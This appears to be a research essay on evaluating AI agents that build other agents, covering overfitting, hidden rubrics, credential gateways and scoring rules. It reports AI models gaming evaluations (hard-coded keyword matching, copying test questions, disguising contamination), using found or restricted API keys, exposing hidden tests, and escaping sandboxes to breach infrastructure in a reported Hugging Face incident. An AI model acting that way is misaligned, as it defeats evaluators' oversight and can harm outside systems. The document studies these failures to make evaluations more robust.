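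A reference condition, Anchor Skill, uses extra information, the procedure labels for each test task, to choose which skill to give the agent. It raised average scores by 7.5, 10.5 and 5.8 points on three models, and improved scores in all 24 combinations of model, harness and domain. The three automatic methods changed the averages by between −2.4 and +5.7 points, and each lowered the agent's score in at least one combination.

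The labels don't explain all of this difference. Anchor Skill also has better skills to choose from, because the curators' software could see the correct answers when it extracted them from training tasks. The test labels come from an analysis that used the test answers. Gao and colleagues therefore treat Anchor Skill as a diagnostic aid that nobody could deploy. Its results show that the training tasks contain useful lessons, so an automatic method that gains nothing has probably failed to extract those lessons or to apply them to the right tasks.

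### How the four splits compare

The AgentSWE column covers creation and editing tasks, and the EvoAgentBench column covers the automatic methods.

| Information or resource | Meta-Agent Challenge | CoEvoBench | AgentSWE | EvoAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Objective, interface and suggested strategies | Task brief, tool documentation and a starting harness | Detailed requirement in four parts | Training task prompts |
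| Tasks for development | 60 to 732 in the four domains with stated sizes | 20 to 235 visible and 40 to 470 selection tasks per domain | Two cases | 87 to 182 training tasks per domain |
| Feedback | Right or wrong for each problem, plus overall accuracy | Run records on visible tasks, scores only on selection tasks | Scores and summarised feedback | Graders' verdicts and records of the method's own runs |
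| Scoring rule | Accuracy, which the builder knows | Task success or reward, which the builder knows | Requirement known, rubric hidden | Each domain's own grader |
| Link between development and test tasks | Same kind of work, sometimes from a different exam | Same task pool, with related variants kept together | Same requirement, with new clauses and combinations | At least one shared procedure |
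| What the builder or method can change | The program around a fixed model | Model weights and harness | A new agent, or permitted parts of an existing one | Stored skills, cases or prompts |
| Development limits | 12 or 24 hours, with capped model use | 24 hours, four processors and a 100-dollar teacher budget | Capped time and number of submissions | Training data only, before any test begins |

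A builder's rank could change from one benchmark to the next. A builder that is good at finding bugs in hundreds of failed runs has an advantage in CoEvoBench, but in AgentSWE it has only two cases to learn from and must work out the rest from the text. The Meta-Agent Challenge falls between them, since its builder knows which problems it got wrong but has to work out why. Comparing the published scores wouldn't show which builders are better at what, because the benchmarks use different builders, tasks and underlying models.

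### When is a hidden scoring rule fair?

AgentSWE hides its rubrics from builders, just as customers don't usually give contractors a marking scheme. This keeps builders from tailoring their work to the rubrics. A rubric can still be unfair, though, if it penalises a builder for something that wasn't in the requirement.

For the PDF translator, the rubric gives 35 points for a complete translation with correct terminology, 35 for preserving formulas, data and other scientific content, and 30 for layout, the paragraph map, the viewer and other details. Wang and colleagues also cap the score for serious failures. An agent that delivers a valid PDF without the viewer and paragraph map can score at most 75, although these two items are worth only 16 points. The builder doesn't know about this cap, but the rule is fair because the builder knows that both items are compulsory and has no good reason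 to leave them out.

Hidden rubric weights are a bigger problem when the builder can't finish everything. Suppose it has an hour left and can either improve the viewer or fix errors in the formulas. It can guess that accurate formulas matter more in a scientific paper, and here the rubric does give them more weight. But another customer might need the viewer for a demonstration tomorrow and tolerate a few wrong symbols. If the requirement doesn't say which matters more, a low score may only mean that the builder guessed differently from the person who wrote the rubric.

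Similar problems can arise even when the basic scoring rule is public. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the builders knew there was a time limit, but several delivered agents scored zero because they ran out of time before returning their answers, and the evaluators discarded everything those agents had worked out so far. Zero is a reasonable score for a claim about reliable software, since a customer who receives nothing can't use the unfinished work, but it is a poor measure of mathematical ability.

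The same scoring rule can be fair or unfair depending on what information the builder receives. In the wholesaler's order database, suppose the rubric gives no marks to an agent that changes a cancelled order. This is fair if the requirement says that cancelled orders must stay as they are and the manual explains that status code 4 means "cancelled", because a builder that gets this wrong has overlooked something it could have known. Without the manual, the rule is unfair because it tests whether the builder can guess what a 4 means.

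Hidden rules probably don't explain most of the low scores in AgentSWE. In the main creation experiments, 157 of 270 recorded test runs failed the basic validity checks, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. A builder can know that its agent shouldn't crash without seeing the rubric. In eight of its ten editing runs, the builder DeepSeek-V4-Pro also received feedback identifying a requirement its agent was violating, but the agent it delivered still violated that requirement on the held-out cases.

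Some rubric items may still be unfair. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drafted both the requirements and the rubrics, which Wang and colleagues then reviewed and revised. An assumption the model made while drafting could have ended up in a rubric without being stated in the requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the creation tasks and took part in them as a builder. It came only third of five on those tasks, so familiarity with its own writing gave it no obvious advantage.

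Evaluators could look for such gaps by giving the requirement to people who haven't seen the rubric and asking them what the finished agent must do. If nobody mentions something the rubric scores, the evaluators should add it to the requirement or drop it from the rubric. They could also show the rubric to half the builders. If those builders do much better than the rest on items the requirement never stated, the requirement left out part of the job. A gain on items the requirement did state would be harder to interpret, because the rubric may have helped the builders set priorities or shown them how to please the grader.

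## How far do development scores overstate held-out performance?

A builder's last development score is often far higher than its agent's score on held-out tasks. In AgentSWE, Wang and colleagues found 11 creation runs that ended development with at least 90 points out of 100, but the agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

METR treats a large gap between development and held-out scores as a warning sign of overfitting, where the developer has fitted the agent to the development tasks. A large gap can also arise because the developer kept a candidate that scored well by luck, or because the held-out tasks require things that the development tasks did not.

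### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 51 tasks. Its score will vary by chance, with a standard error of 7 percentage points:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{51}} \approx 0.07$$

If the developer tests only this agent, the score is as likely to be too low as too high. If the developer instead tests ten equally good agents whose scores vary independently, the best score will be about 11 points too high. This is because the highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean (1.54 × 7 ≈ 11). An agent that solves half the tasks will then appear to solve about 61%.

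The same calculation gives the expected overstatement for other numbers of candidates and tasks:

| Equally good, independent candidates | 51 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 8 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 11 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 9 points |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates and halves when the number of tasks quadruples. A developer with ten candidates and 51 tasks would reduce it more by adding 150 tasks than by discarding half the candidates.

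Real candidates are rarely independent, because developers usually make each one by revising an earlier one. Two versions of an agent tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so testing both gives a developer less chance of a lucky score than testing two independent agents would. If any two candidates' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected overstatement for ten candidates on 51 tasks falls from 11 points to under 8. The overstatement also shrinks if one candidate is much better than the rest, since the developer would probably have chosen that one anyway.

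Xiao and colleagues report a CoEvoBench run in which GPT-6 Astra developed an agent for AppWorld. The final candidate solved 42 of the 51 selection tasks (82%) but only 22 of the 51 test tasks (43%). They chose this run to show how much selection scores can overstate test performance, so its 39-point gap may not be typical.

On the simple calculation, choosing the luckiest candidate explains only part of that gap. Even with 16 candidates, the most in any CoEvoBench run, the expected overstatement is about 12 points. But the 51 tasks aren't independent either, because they are 17 scenes with three variants each. If an agent always passed or failed all three variants together, the set would give only as much information as 17 independent tasks. The standard error would rise to 12 points, and the best of 16 candidates would score about 21 points too high. The test set also has 17 scenes, so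 the test score could easily be another 12 points too low. In this extreme case, chance could account for most of the gap.

A score depends on how the agent behaves in a particular run and on which tasks are in the set. Repeated testing averages out only the variation between runs. In another AppWorld run, Claude Opus 5 tested its final harness on the selection set 22 times and averaged 66%, but the delivered agent scored 49% on the test. The selection scenes may have suited this agent, or the test scenes may be harder. Both AppWorld runs used the same scenes, so a harder test set would have widened both gaps. Evaluators could check whether the test set is harder by running one unchanged agent on both sets.

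Scores don't always fall on the held-out test. In CoEvoBench's software-repair domain, GLM-5.3 trained a model that solved 44 of the 200 selection tasks, then 43 when tested on them again. The system it submitted from that run scored 23.7% on the held-out test, slightly above its selection scores of about 22%.

### Fitting the agent to the visible tasks

A builder can get a high development score without building a working agent. In one AgentSWE task, the builder has to produce an agent that analyses databases. Qwen3.6 delivered a 2,073-line script that never called the language model. It searched each request for phrases from the two development cases and ran database queries written for those cases. Its development score started at 38, peaked at 99 and ended at 96. The held-out cases required other analyses of other databases. The script scored zero on them because it failed to recognise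 five of the six requests and looked for a missing table in the other.

Fitting to the development tasks is easier to isolate in AgentSWE's optimization tasks, where builders improve a working agent's score on an established benchmark. The development and held-out tasks come from the same pool, so the gap between their scores can't be due to a broader held-out test. Wang and colleagues also measure each agent's gain over the agent the builder started with, which cancels out differences in difficulty between the two sets. Across 25 runs, the average gain was 13.1 points on the development tasks and 1.8 on the held-out tasks. In nine of those runs, the agent improved on the development tasks but got worse on the held-out ones.

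Wang and colleagues found agents that were specialised to the visible tasks in 14 of the 25 runs. Selection probably also contributed to the overstatement, because the evaluators froze whichever version had the highest development score. In 19 runs, that version solved at most one more development task than the runner-up, a difference that could easily be luck, and in eight of those runs the two tied.

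The most striking case is from PinchBench, a set of office and productivity tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro built an agent that matched keywords in each request to instructions for the task categories it had seen. The agent gained 59.4 points on the development tasks but lost 15.1 on the held-out tasks, where it did worse than the original agent on 20 tasks and better on six. That split would be unlikely by chance if the tasks varied independently. However, the original agent's score had a standard deviation of 20.8 points across repeated evaluations, far more than independent variation over 40 tasks could produce. Something may have affected whole evaluation sessions, so the size of this loss is uncertain, and the averages over all 25 runs are better evidence.

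### Held-out tasks that test more

In AgentSWE's creation and editing tasks, the held-out cases go beyond what the development cases cover. This kind of difference can make an agent do worse on the final test than in development, even if its builder did not fit the agent to the development cases or rely on a lucky score.

For example, in one editing task, the builder must add crash recovery to OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The development cases include lost responses and outdated messages. One held-out case pauses, resumes and cancels a job, then sends a burst of late messages. Under the requirement, these messages must change nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol's version kept the job cancelled but accepted all 80 messages, and its log and revision counter grew with each one. The builder could have learned this rule from the requirement, but no development case had tested this sequence of events.

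This is a reasonable way to test whether a customer would get what the requirement describes, but it makes the gap hard to interpret because all three causes can operate at once. The builder can fit its agent to the two visible cases, and in a creation task it can submit up to ten versions and stop after a lucky score. The agent then faces situations that neither visible case contained.

So the average of 9.9 doesn't measure overfitting alone. Wang and colleagues also chose those 11 runs by their development scores, which favours lucky ones. Still, the runs that looked almost finished during development did no better than the rest on the held-out cases, where all 50 creation runs averaged 11.2 and 20 of them scored zero.

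Evaluators could separate the causes by adding new cases that test only what the visible cases tested. A drop in score from the visible cases to these new ones would reflect fitting and luck. A further drop on the full held-out set would show how much of the requirement the agent never learned to handle.

A small gap between development and held-out scores can also be misleading. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to build harnesses that help a weaker model answer questions about what people believe and want. Each builder received 195 labelled questions, and the evaluation used 3,900 from the same four benchmarks. The best harness raised the weaker model's average accuracy from 49% to 91%. Even if the test included all 195 questions and the harness answered every one correctly, the overlap would have added less than a percentage point to the average.

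On one of the four benchmarks, BigToM, the best harnesses turned the task into fixed rules. These rules also worked on the hidden questions, because BigToM's questions all come from templates. They might not work on similar questions from another source. Held-out tasks can reveal overfitting to particular questions but not to patterns that run through the whole benchmark.

### Attempts to improve held-out scores

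Giving builders four development cases instead of two did not clearly help. Wang and colleagues also tried two additions to the builder's instructions. The table gives the average held-out score without and with each addition, over three runs per condition.

| Addition | PDF translation | Editable slides |
|---|---|---|
| A prescribed design | 39.2 → 40.4 | 29.6 → 7.4 |
| An instruction to write and run more tests | 39.2 → 48.9 | 29.6 → 31.2 |

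For the prescribed design, Wang and colleagues told the builder which components the agent needed and how to connect them. They wrote a separate design for each task, but this made little difference to PDF translation, and the slide agents did much worse. Under the instruction to test, the builder had to make at least six varied cases of its own, write down the expected outcome of each, and run the agent on them. This instruction looks like the most promising change, but its 9.7-point gain on PDF translation is within the variation between runs. On slides, the standard deviation between runs fell from 12.6 to 4.5 points, which might mean that testing makes the result more reliable, but three runs are too few to tell.

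In a further experiment, they rebuilt all ten creation agents and gave each one 1,500 seconds per case instead of 600. The last development scores averaged 70.3, and the held-out scores averaged 31.5. The theorem-proving agent's score fell from 100 to 16.7. No agent reached the new time limit, yet 20 of the 60 held-out runs produced no valid result. The time limit had rarely been a problem in the main experiments either, where only 15 of 270 recorded runs reached it.

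This experiment also changed the models and added a requirement, so it can't show how much the extra time helped. But nobody picked these ten runs for their high development scores, so their 39-point gap is a better guide to AgentSWE's usual gap than the gap in the 11 runs that reached 90.

### Do frequent queries make agents worse?

If builders overfit by reacting to every score, those that check their scores less often might build better agents. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues found that builders with higher final scores worked for longer and waited longer between checks, but the number of checks was only weakly related to the final score.

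This is weak evidence about overfitting, because a builder whose agent was poor throughout can get a low final score without any gap. The interval between queries also depends on the length of the run, so the two strongest predictors overlap. Lu and colleagues also adjusted for the domain but not for the builder, so stronger models may have worked longer and built better agents. A proper test would give the same builder different query limits and compare both its final scores and its gaps.

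### Remedies and their costs

Evaluators can reduce fitting by returning only a total score. A score on 51 tasks has 52 possible values, whereas a right-or-wrong mark for each task allows 2<sup>51</sup> patterns, so the builder learns much less about individual tasks from the total. But the builder also can't see why its agent failed, so CoEvoBench provides visible tasks with full records as well.

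Total scores still leak information if a developer can request enough of them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a contest with yes-or-no questions. A contestant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers can score well above 50% on the leaderboard, although they are no better than guessing on new questions.

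Query limits make such attacks harder and leave fewer chances for a lucky score. AgentSWE allows ten submissions in creation tasks and five in the others. In the calculation above, cutting ten candidates to five only reduces the expected overstatement on 51 tasks from 11 points to 8, and it halves the builder's chances to find bugs. A strict limit also discourages builders from retesting their finalists, which is one of the best ways to avoid choosing a candidate because of one lucky run. Evaluators could instead limit the number of different candidates and allow repeated tests of each.

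Evaluators can remove the selection bias by using a test set only once, after the choice is final. The score is still noisy, with the same 7-point standard error for 51 tasks, and evaluators need new tasks for the next agent to keep this protection. In practice, benchmarks reuse their test sets for many builders, so anyone who looks only at the winner's score is again choosing the highest of many noisy scores. Wang and colleagues have also published AgentSWE's held-out cases and rubrics, so developers may train future builders on them, deliberately or not.

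*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced Thresholdout, an algorithm for reusing held-out data more safely. For each query, it computes the result on both the visible data and the hidden data. If the two results are close, it returns the visible one, so the developer learns only that the hidden one is similar. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and counts the query against a fixed limit. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so that the developer can't work out the hidden result from exactly when the answers change. A developer can make a very large number of queries as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

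Comparing scores on two sets of tasks to detect overfitting works best with thousands of tasks. In CoEvoBench, AppWorld has 27 visible tasks and 51 selection tasks. If an agent solves half the tasks in each set, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of 12 points. Without any overfitting, the scores would still differ by more than 10 points about 40% of the time, so a 10-point threshold would often give false positives. A much higher threshold would miss serious overfitting. With 10,000 tasks in each set, the standard error would be 0.7 points.

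Blum and Hardt's Ladder method uses a simpler rule. The leaderboard shows the best score so far and changes only when a new submission beats it by more than a set step. It then shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. The developer therefore doesn't see small differences, which are the most likely to be noise. The possible error in the best displayed score grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Both methods assume that future tasks come from the same source as the hidden ones, so neither helps when the final test covers more than the development tasks did.

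In Astra's AppWorld run, the Ladder would have hidden two informative changes in score. Five of Astra's versions solved 30, 35, 38, 34 and 42 selection tasks. With a step of five tasks, the leaderboard would have shown 30, 30, 40, 40 and 40. Astra learned from the fall from 38 to 34 that its trained weights had stopped helping after it revised the harness, and the rise to 42 suggested that retraining had solved the problem. But four tasks out of 51 is close to one standard error, so the Ladder might also have stopped Astra from reacting to noise.

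## Which credentials and access tokens may the agent use?

Hiding the test tasks and limiting score queries works only if a builder has no other way to reach those tasks. But a builder usually needs some passwords and keys to do its job, and the wrong one can let it bypass every limit. Evaluators can decide which credentials to provide based on what each one is for.

### Logins, resources and test secrets

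Some credentials are part of the task. An agent that corrects the wholesaler's orders needs a login to the orders database, just as an employee would. Using a login properly can also be part of the skill being tested. Xiao and colleagues report that in CoEvoBench's AppWorld domain, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both built login handling into their harnesses.

The agent should have its task login in both phases, with the same rights each time but on separate copies of the system. If a builder develops the agent with an administrator's login and the delivered agent gets a clerk's, it may fail because it relies on rights it no longer has, and the gap between development and test scores will look like overfitting. Using an administrator's login in both phases could be worse if it also gives the agent access to the table where the evaluators keep the corrected orders. The right login also depends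 on whether the claim is about the agent acting as an employee or as an intruder.

Other credentials give access to resources such as a language model, a search service or a restricted dataset. A builder needs a model key to try out its agent, and the delivered agent needs one during the test. Each key should have its own allowance, so that the builder can't use up the agent's share. Credentials for resources that only the builder needs should stop working at the freeze. For example, if a delivered agent in CoEvoBench could still call the teacher model that supplied its training data, its score would partly measure the teacher's ability.

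Finally, a test secret unlocks scoring on the test set. Only the evaluators' scoring script needs it.

| Credential | Development phase | Frozen evaluation phase | What a wrong choice does to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task login | Builder and agent use it on a development copy | Agent has the same rights on a fresh copy | Too few rights cause failures unrelated to ability; too many may expose answers |
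| Model or search key | Builder and agent share a development quota | Agent has a separate quota | A missing key makes the task impossible; an unlimited key inflates the score |
| Teacher key or training dataset | Builder uses it within a budget | Nobody uses it, unless the deployed agent would | The score partly measures the teacher, or the agent looks up answers |
| Test secret | Evaluators keep it | Only the scoring script uses it | The builder can practise on the test, which inflates the score |

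### How a gateway works

Evaluators can let an agent use a credential without giving it a copy. Docker's *Credentials* describes how to do this with SSH keys, which prove a user's identity to another computer. The private key stays on the user's machine, and programs in the agent's sandbox can request signatures made with it. Those programs can still use the key to access any system that accepts it, so evaluators also need to control the requests.

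In the Meta-Agent Challenge, a gateway in the evaluation container relays model calls, enforces the quotas and keeps a log. The builder gets the gateway's address and a key as environment variables (settings that a program reads when it runs). Lu and colleagues worried that a builder might ask the same provider for a stronger model, use a leaked key for another service, or run a model of its own. Because the gateway can't detect calls that bypass it, they also scan the builder's code for forbidden libraries and connections, and an AI auditor reads the code and the record of each run afterwards.

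Scoring on the test set requires the test secret. A builder's scoring request names the set of problems to use, so a builder could otherwise ask for the test set by changing one word. The secret is inside the scoring script, which isn't in the builder's container until development ends, so a builder that searches its own container for 12 hours won't find it.

While Lu and colleagues were developing the benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited a flaw that exposed every development question and answer in the science domain. The attack didn't reach the test set. But the evaluation container holds the answers to both sets, so keeping the test answers secret still depends on the isolation between the two containers.

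In AgentSWE, Wang and colleagues keep two things out of the builder's workspace: credentials and the settings that determine which model answers a call. A gateway sends the delivered agents' calls to GPT-5.6 Sol in creation and optimization tasks and to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in editing tasks. An agent therefore can't improve its score by requesting a stronger model, and a builder has no provider key to leave in its code. Builders can still test their work. Wang and colleagues told some builders to run their own test cases and pointed them to a connection that the official runs also use.

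The score partly measures the model behind the gateway. AgentSWE-Lite, a cheaper version of the benchmark, uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to run and judge the agents in all three task families. Wang and colleagues warn that AgentSWE-Lite's creation and optimization scores are not comparable with those from the main experiments.

A gateway can also fail. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* asks whether the services a task requires stay accessible throughout the evaluation and whether, if one goes down, the evaluation stops or handles the error properly. An unhandled outage during one agent's test could be mistaken for a difference in ability.

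### Eight runs without a working key

Lu and colleagues needed examples of cheating to check their AI auditor. They first told builders to look for and exploit weaknesses in the evaluation, but frontier models nearly always refused. So they ran builders without a valid key for the model that their agents were supposed to call. In seven of eight runs, the builder clearly broke the rules. In the other, it delivered a valid agent anyway.

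The auditor flagged five of 117 runs in the main experiments, where the builders had working access, so this result doesn't mean that builders usually cheat. With only eight runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to nearly 100%, and the mix of builders may have differed. Still, the difference in rates is so large that the missing key is the most likely explanation for most of it.

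The trial is weaker evidence that the auditor is reliable. The auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight runs, but only one of them was clean, so an auditor that flagged every run would have agreed on seven.

An impossible task is a bad measure of capability because an honest agent can't succeed. Suppose two equally skilled builders have no working model key. One reports the problem and scores zero, while the other uses a key it found in a log and scores 60. The 60-point difference measures the second builder's willingness to use someone else's key and its luck in finding one. Builders in PostTrainBench, where agents train language models, did use keys they had found. Evaluators may well want to test how an agent behaves when stuck, but they should report the result as a finding about conduct.

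Too small a text-token budget causes a similar problem that is harder to notice. If the wholesaler's manual is 300,000 text tokens long and an agent may use only 200,000, no agent can read it all. The score will then depend partly on which pages each agent skips. Such a score could be useful to a customer who can't afford more tokens, but it isn't evidence that the agent would fail with the whole manual.

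The Kang Lab checklist covers whether evaluators have verified that each task is solvable, and whether the benchmark includes a program that can solve them all automatically. That program should run with the same credentials and limits as the agent. If an engineer runs it with a personal key, it can succeed even when the agent's key has expired.

Evaluators can also reward agents for admitting failure. AgentSWE's crash-recovery task awards up to 10 of its 100 points for honest reporting. On one held-out case, an agent built by GPT-5.6 Sol said that it was blocked. It achieved none of the five required outcomes and scored 4 points, two of them for honest reporting. That is a sensible score for a task the agent could have done. If the evaluators had caused the failure by supplying a key that didn't work, they would have needed to discard the result and rerun the case.

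### Time, calls and money

A working key without a limit can make two scores incomparable. Suppose an agent can tell whether its answer is right, perhaps because it can run a set of tests, and tries again when it fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the expected share of tasks it solves within *k* attempts is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The table applies this formula to two invented agents.

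| Agent | One attempt | Two attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 51% | 97% |
| B | 20% | 36% | 89% |

Suppose agent A succeeds on 30% of attempts and agent B on 20%. If a quota allows two attempts per task, A scores 51% and B scores 36%. If B has an unmetered key and makes ten attempts while A still makes two, B scores 89% to A's 51%, although B is worse on any equal budget. The evaluators couldn't correct for this afterwards without a log of the calls, because a score of 89% could come from an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and tries ten times, or from one that succeeds 67% of the time and tries twice. Extra attempts usually help less than this, because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks.

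A budget therefore has to cover everything an agent could use to raise its score. In AgentSWE's version of PinchBench, an agent may make at most 20 model calls per task and use at most 600 seconds and 200,000 text tokens. In the Meta-Agent Challenge's science domain, Lu and colleagues also allow 2,500 web searches in each phase.

Time limits affect some builders much more than others. Wang and colleagues give builders eight hours for a creation task, five for an editing task and 16 for an optimization task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash delivered nothing on six of the ten editing tasks, and on most of those it worked until the budget ran out without submitting a version. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Claude Opus 4.6 used up its development time in 13 of 15 runs. More time might have helped these builders, but they may also have planned badly. Lu and colleagues found that builders rarely checked how much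 time they had left.

In CoEvoBench, builders can run a command that shows the remaining time, and their instructions tell them to finish their nomination once less than 30 minutes remain. This reduces the risk that a builder with a good agent will score badly because the builder lost track of time. Evaluators who want to test time management could leave out the instruction, but they should still provide the command.

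Money is harder to equalise. Of CoEvoBench's 100-dollar teacher budget, Astra spent only 2 to 3 dollars per run on average, and Opus 5 spent the most, at 44 to 58 dollars. The cap probably didn't hold builders back much, although individual runs may have come closer to it. The budget doesn't limit spending on the builders' own model calls, which averaged from 23 dollars for GLM-5.3 to 160 dollars for Qwen3.8-max. The comparison is fair as a test of what a builder can achieve in 24 hours with the same processors and teacher budget, but a comparison of value for money would have to include all of these costs.

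### The Hugging Face incident

Quotas and test secrets work only if the agent stays inside its environment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026, several OpenAI models got past the controls isolating them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was the main driver of the incident.

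The models seem to have been looking for information about the evaluation that an information split normally withholds. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were taking. METR's review in August concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

The behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

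Evaluators therefore can't assume an environment is isolated just because earlier models stayed inside it. They need to test it against the model they are about to evaluate, monitor connections during the run, and investigate small escapes before continuing. It would also be safer to keep test answers and secrets off any infrastructure that the agent's environment shares with other systems.

The incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would try to escape, because these models were doing hacking tasks with reduced safeguards. The outside evidence is also limited. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of the earlier warning signs.

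### What the agent can do and what it may do

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. On that view, better barriers would have solved only part of the problem, because the models also did things their developers did not want. Access is technically possible if an attempt would succeed, and authorised if the evaluators have permitted it. An agent may find a working password in a log file that it is not authorised to use, or be given a login by the evaluators that does not work.

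Authorisation can also depend on the purpose. In AgentSWE's PDF translation task, the requirement describes a search service, but one development case prohibits searches. CoEvoBench gives builders tools to create and run practice environments but forbids using those tools to fetch protected evaluation environments. Its software-repair instructions also forbid builders to retrieve protected solutions "even if publicly downloadable".

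Evaluators have to decide whether builders may use something the rules don't mention. The Meta-Agent Challenge allows only the model service it provides. CoEvoBench is more permissive about training data, and describes the datasets it supplies as "starting resources, not a whitelist". This lets builders show that they can find good data, but they have to judge for themselves whether each download is acceptable. Xiao and colleagues confirmed that builders had accessed prohibited data in 22 of 75 runs with the larger starting model. That category includes reading files outside the workspace, so builders didn't necessarily take test answers in all 22 runs.

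A clear rule should also cover what to do when authorised access fails. The Meta-Agent Challenge's instructions for mathematics threaten disqualification for using another model service, but they don't say what a builder should do if its own key is invalid. A more complete rule might read:

> You may use only the credentials listed in ACCESS.md, for the purposes and within the limits stated there. Do not use any other password, key or access token, even if you find one and it works. Do not try to get around a limit or a blocked connection. If a listed credential fails, or a limit makes the task impossible, write what happened in BLOCKED.md and continue with any work that isn't affected. If we confirm the problem, we will fix it and restart the affected work without a penalty. If you are unsure whether something is allowed, don't do it, and write your question in BLOCKED.md.

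For a benchmark like CoEvoBench, evaluators could add a rule that builders may download any public training data except material from the evaluation tasks. Evaluators would need to name the benchmarks those tasks came from, because builders can't avoid hidden tasks without knowing their source.

The evaluators also have to fix confirmed problems, as promised. Otherwise, an agent that follows the rule and stops when its key doesn't work could score zero, while one that successfully uses a stolen key scores higher. A builder could falsely claim to be blocked to get more time, but the evaluators could check the gateway's log to see whether its calls had failed.

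## How should a run count if the agent used something it was not allowed?

Some agents will break even a clear rule about access, and evaluators must then decide whether to keep, change or throw out the run's score. This choice can greatly change the result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated that the model could handle tasks of about 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending only on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

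### Two questions about one run

In PostTrainBench, an agent has to train a small language model. The agent Kimi K2.5 was supposed to start from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a raw model that can't follow instructions well. After several failed attempts, it submitted the finished version that Qwen's developers had trained. One view is that this run should get no credit, because downloading someone else's model doesn't show that an agent can train one.

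The opposing view is that finding and using a forbidden route is also a capability, and one that matters for risk. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits took skill. In one case, METR found that the model had put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. If such a run counts as a plain failure, the score doesn't distinguish the model from one that got stuck.

One view is about whether the agent can do the task as set, and the other is about what it can achieve if it ignores the rules. Evaluators can accept both views and still disagree about which result should be the headline score when a developer uses it to decide whether a model is dangerous.

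Suppose a task takes an engineer 20 hours, and the agent passes by finding the expected answer in hidden source code. Counting this as a success credits the agent with 20 hours of engineering, although finding the code might take a skilled person ten minutes or a week. To measure skill at exploits, evaluators would need to know how hard each exploit was. Kimi K2.5's download, for example, took almost no skill.

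Counting the exploit as a failure has a different problem. The agent might have been able to do the task honestly, and a run in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could.

### What agents did in PostTrainBench

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent ten hours on one Nvidia H100 processor to train one of four base models for one of seven benchmarks. They ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 combinations. The agents had internet access and could choose their own data and methods. The agents could also run the target benchmark during development, using a script the evaluators supplied, so they could see the test questions. Only a rule stopped them from training on those questions.

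The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the official instruction-tuned versions. Much of the improvement over 7.5% may come from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the untrained models averaged 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. The ICML version of *PostTrainBench* gives a newer figure of 27.9% for the best agent and the same 51.1% for the official versions.

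In a later round of testing, an AI judge flagged 23 cases of contamination, meaning training on test data, across five agents. Twelve of them came from Opus 4.6, in 84 runs. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science exam GPQA, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training scripts, and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

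Other cases are less clear. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on test data for BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. But the dataset's public copy labels the test questions "train", and the agent often didn't notice the mistake. Opus 4.6 once used a public coding dataset that contained problems derived from its target benchmark. The agent's intentions don't matter for a capability score, since contamination can inflate the result either way. They do matter when judging its conduct, because an honest mistake about a misleading label is very different from disguising copied questions.

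The agents also misused an API key. The evaluators had supplied it because some benchmarks need an OpenAI model to grade the answers, and they told the agents to use it for nothing else. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. After hours of failed training, it used the key for that anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the agent's context by then. If so, the run is evidence of poor memory over long sessions as well as of poor conduct.

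Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding forbidden routes, and NIST (2025) warns that cheating may become more common for this reason. PostTrainBench gives only weak support for a general link between capability and cheating. Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags.

### What a flagged run scores

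When the PostTrainBench judge finds a violation, the run gets the score of the untrained base model. This removes any benefit from the forbidden data, but also any legitimate gains the agent made in the same run.

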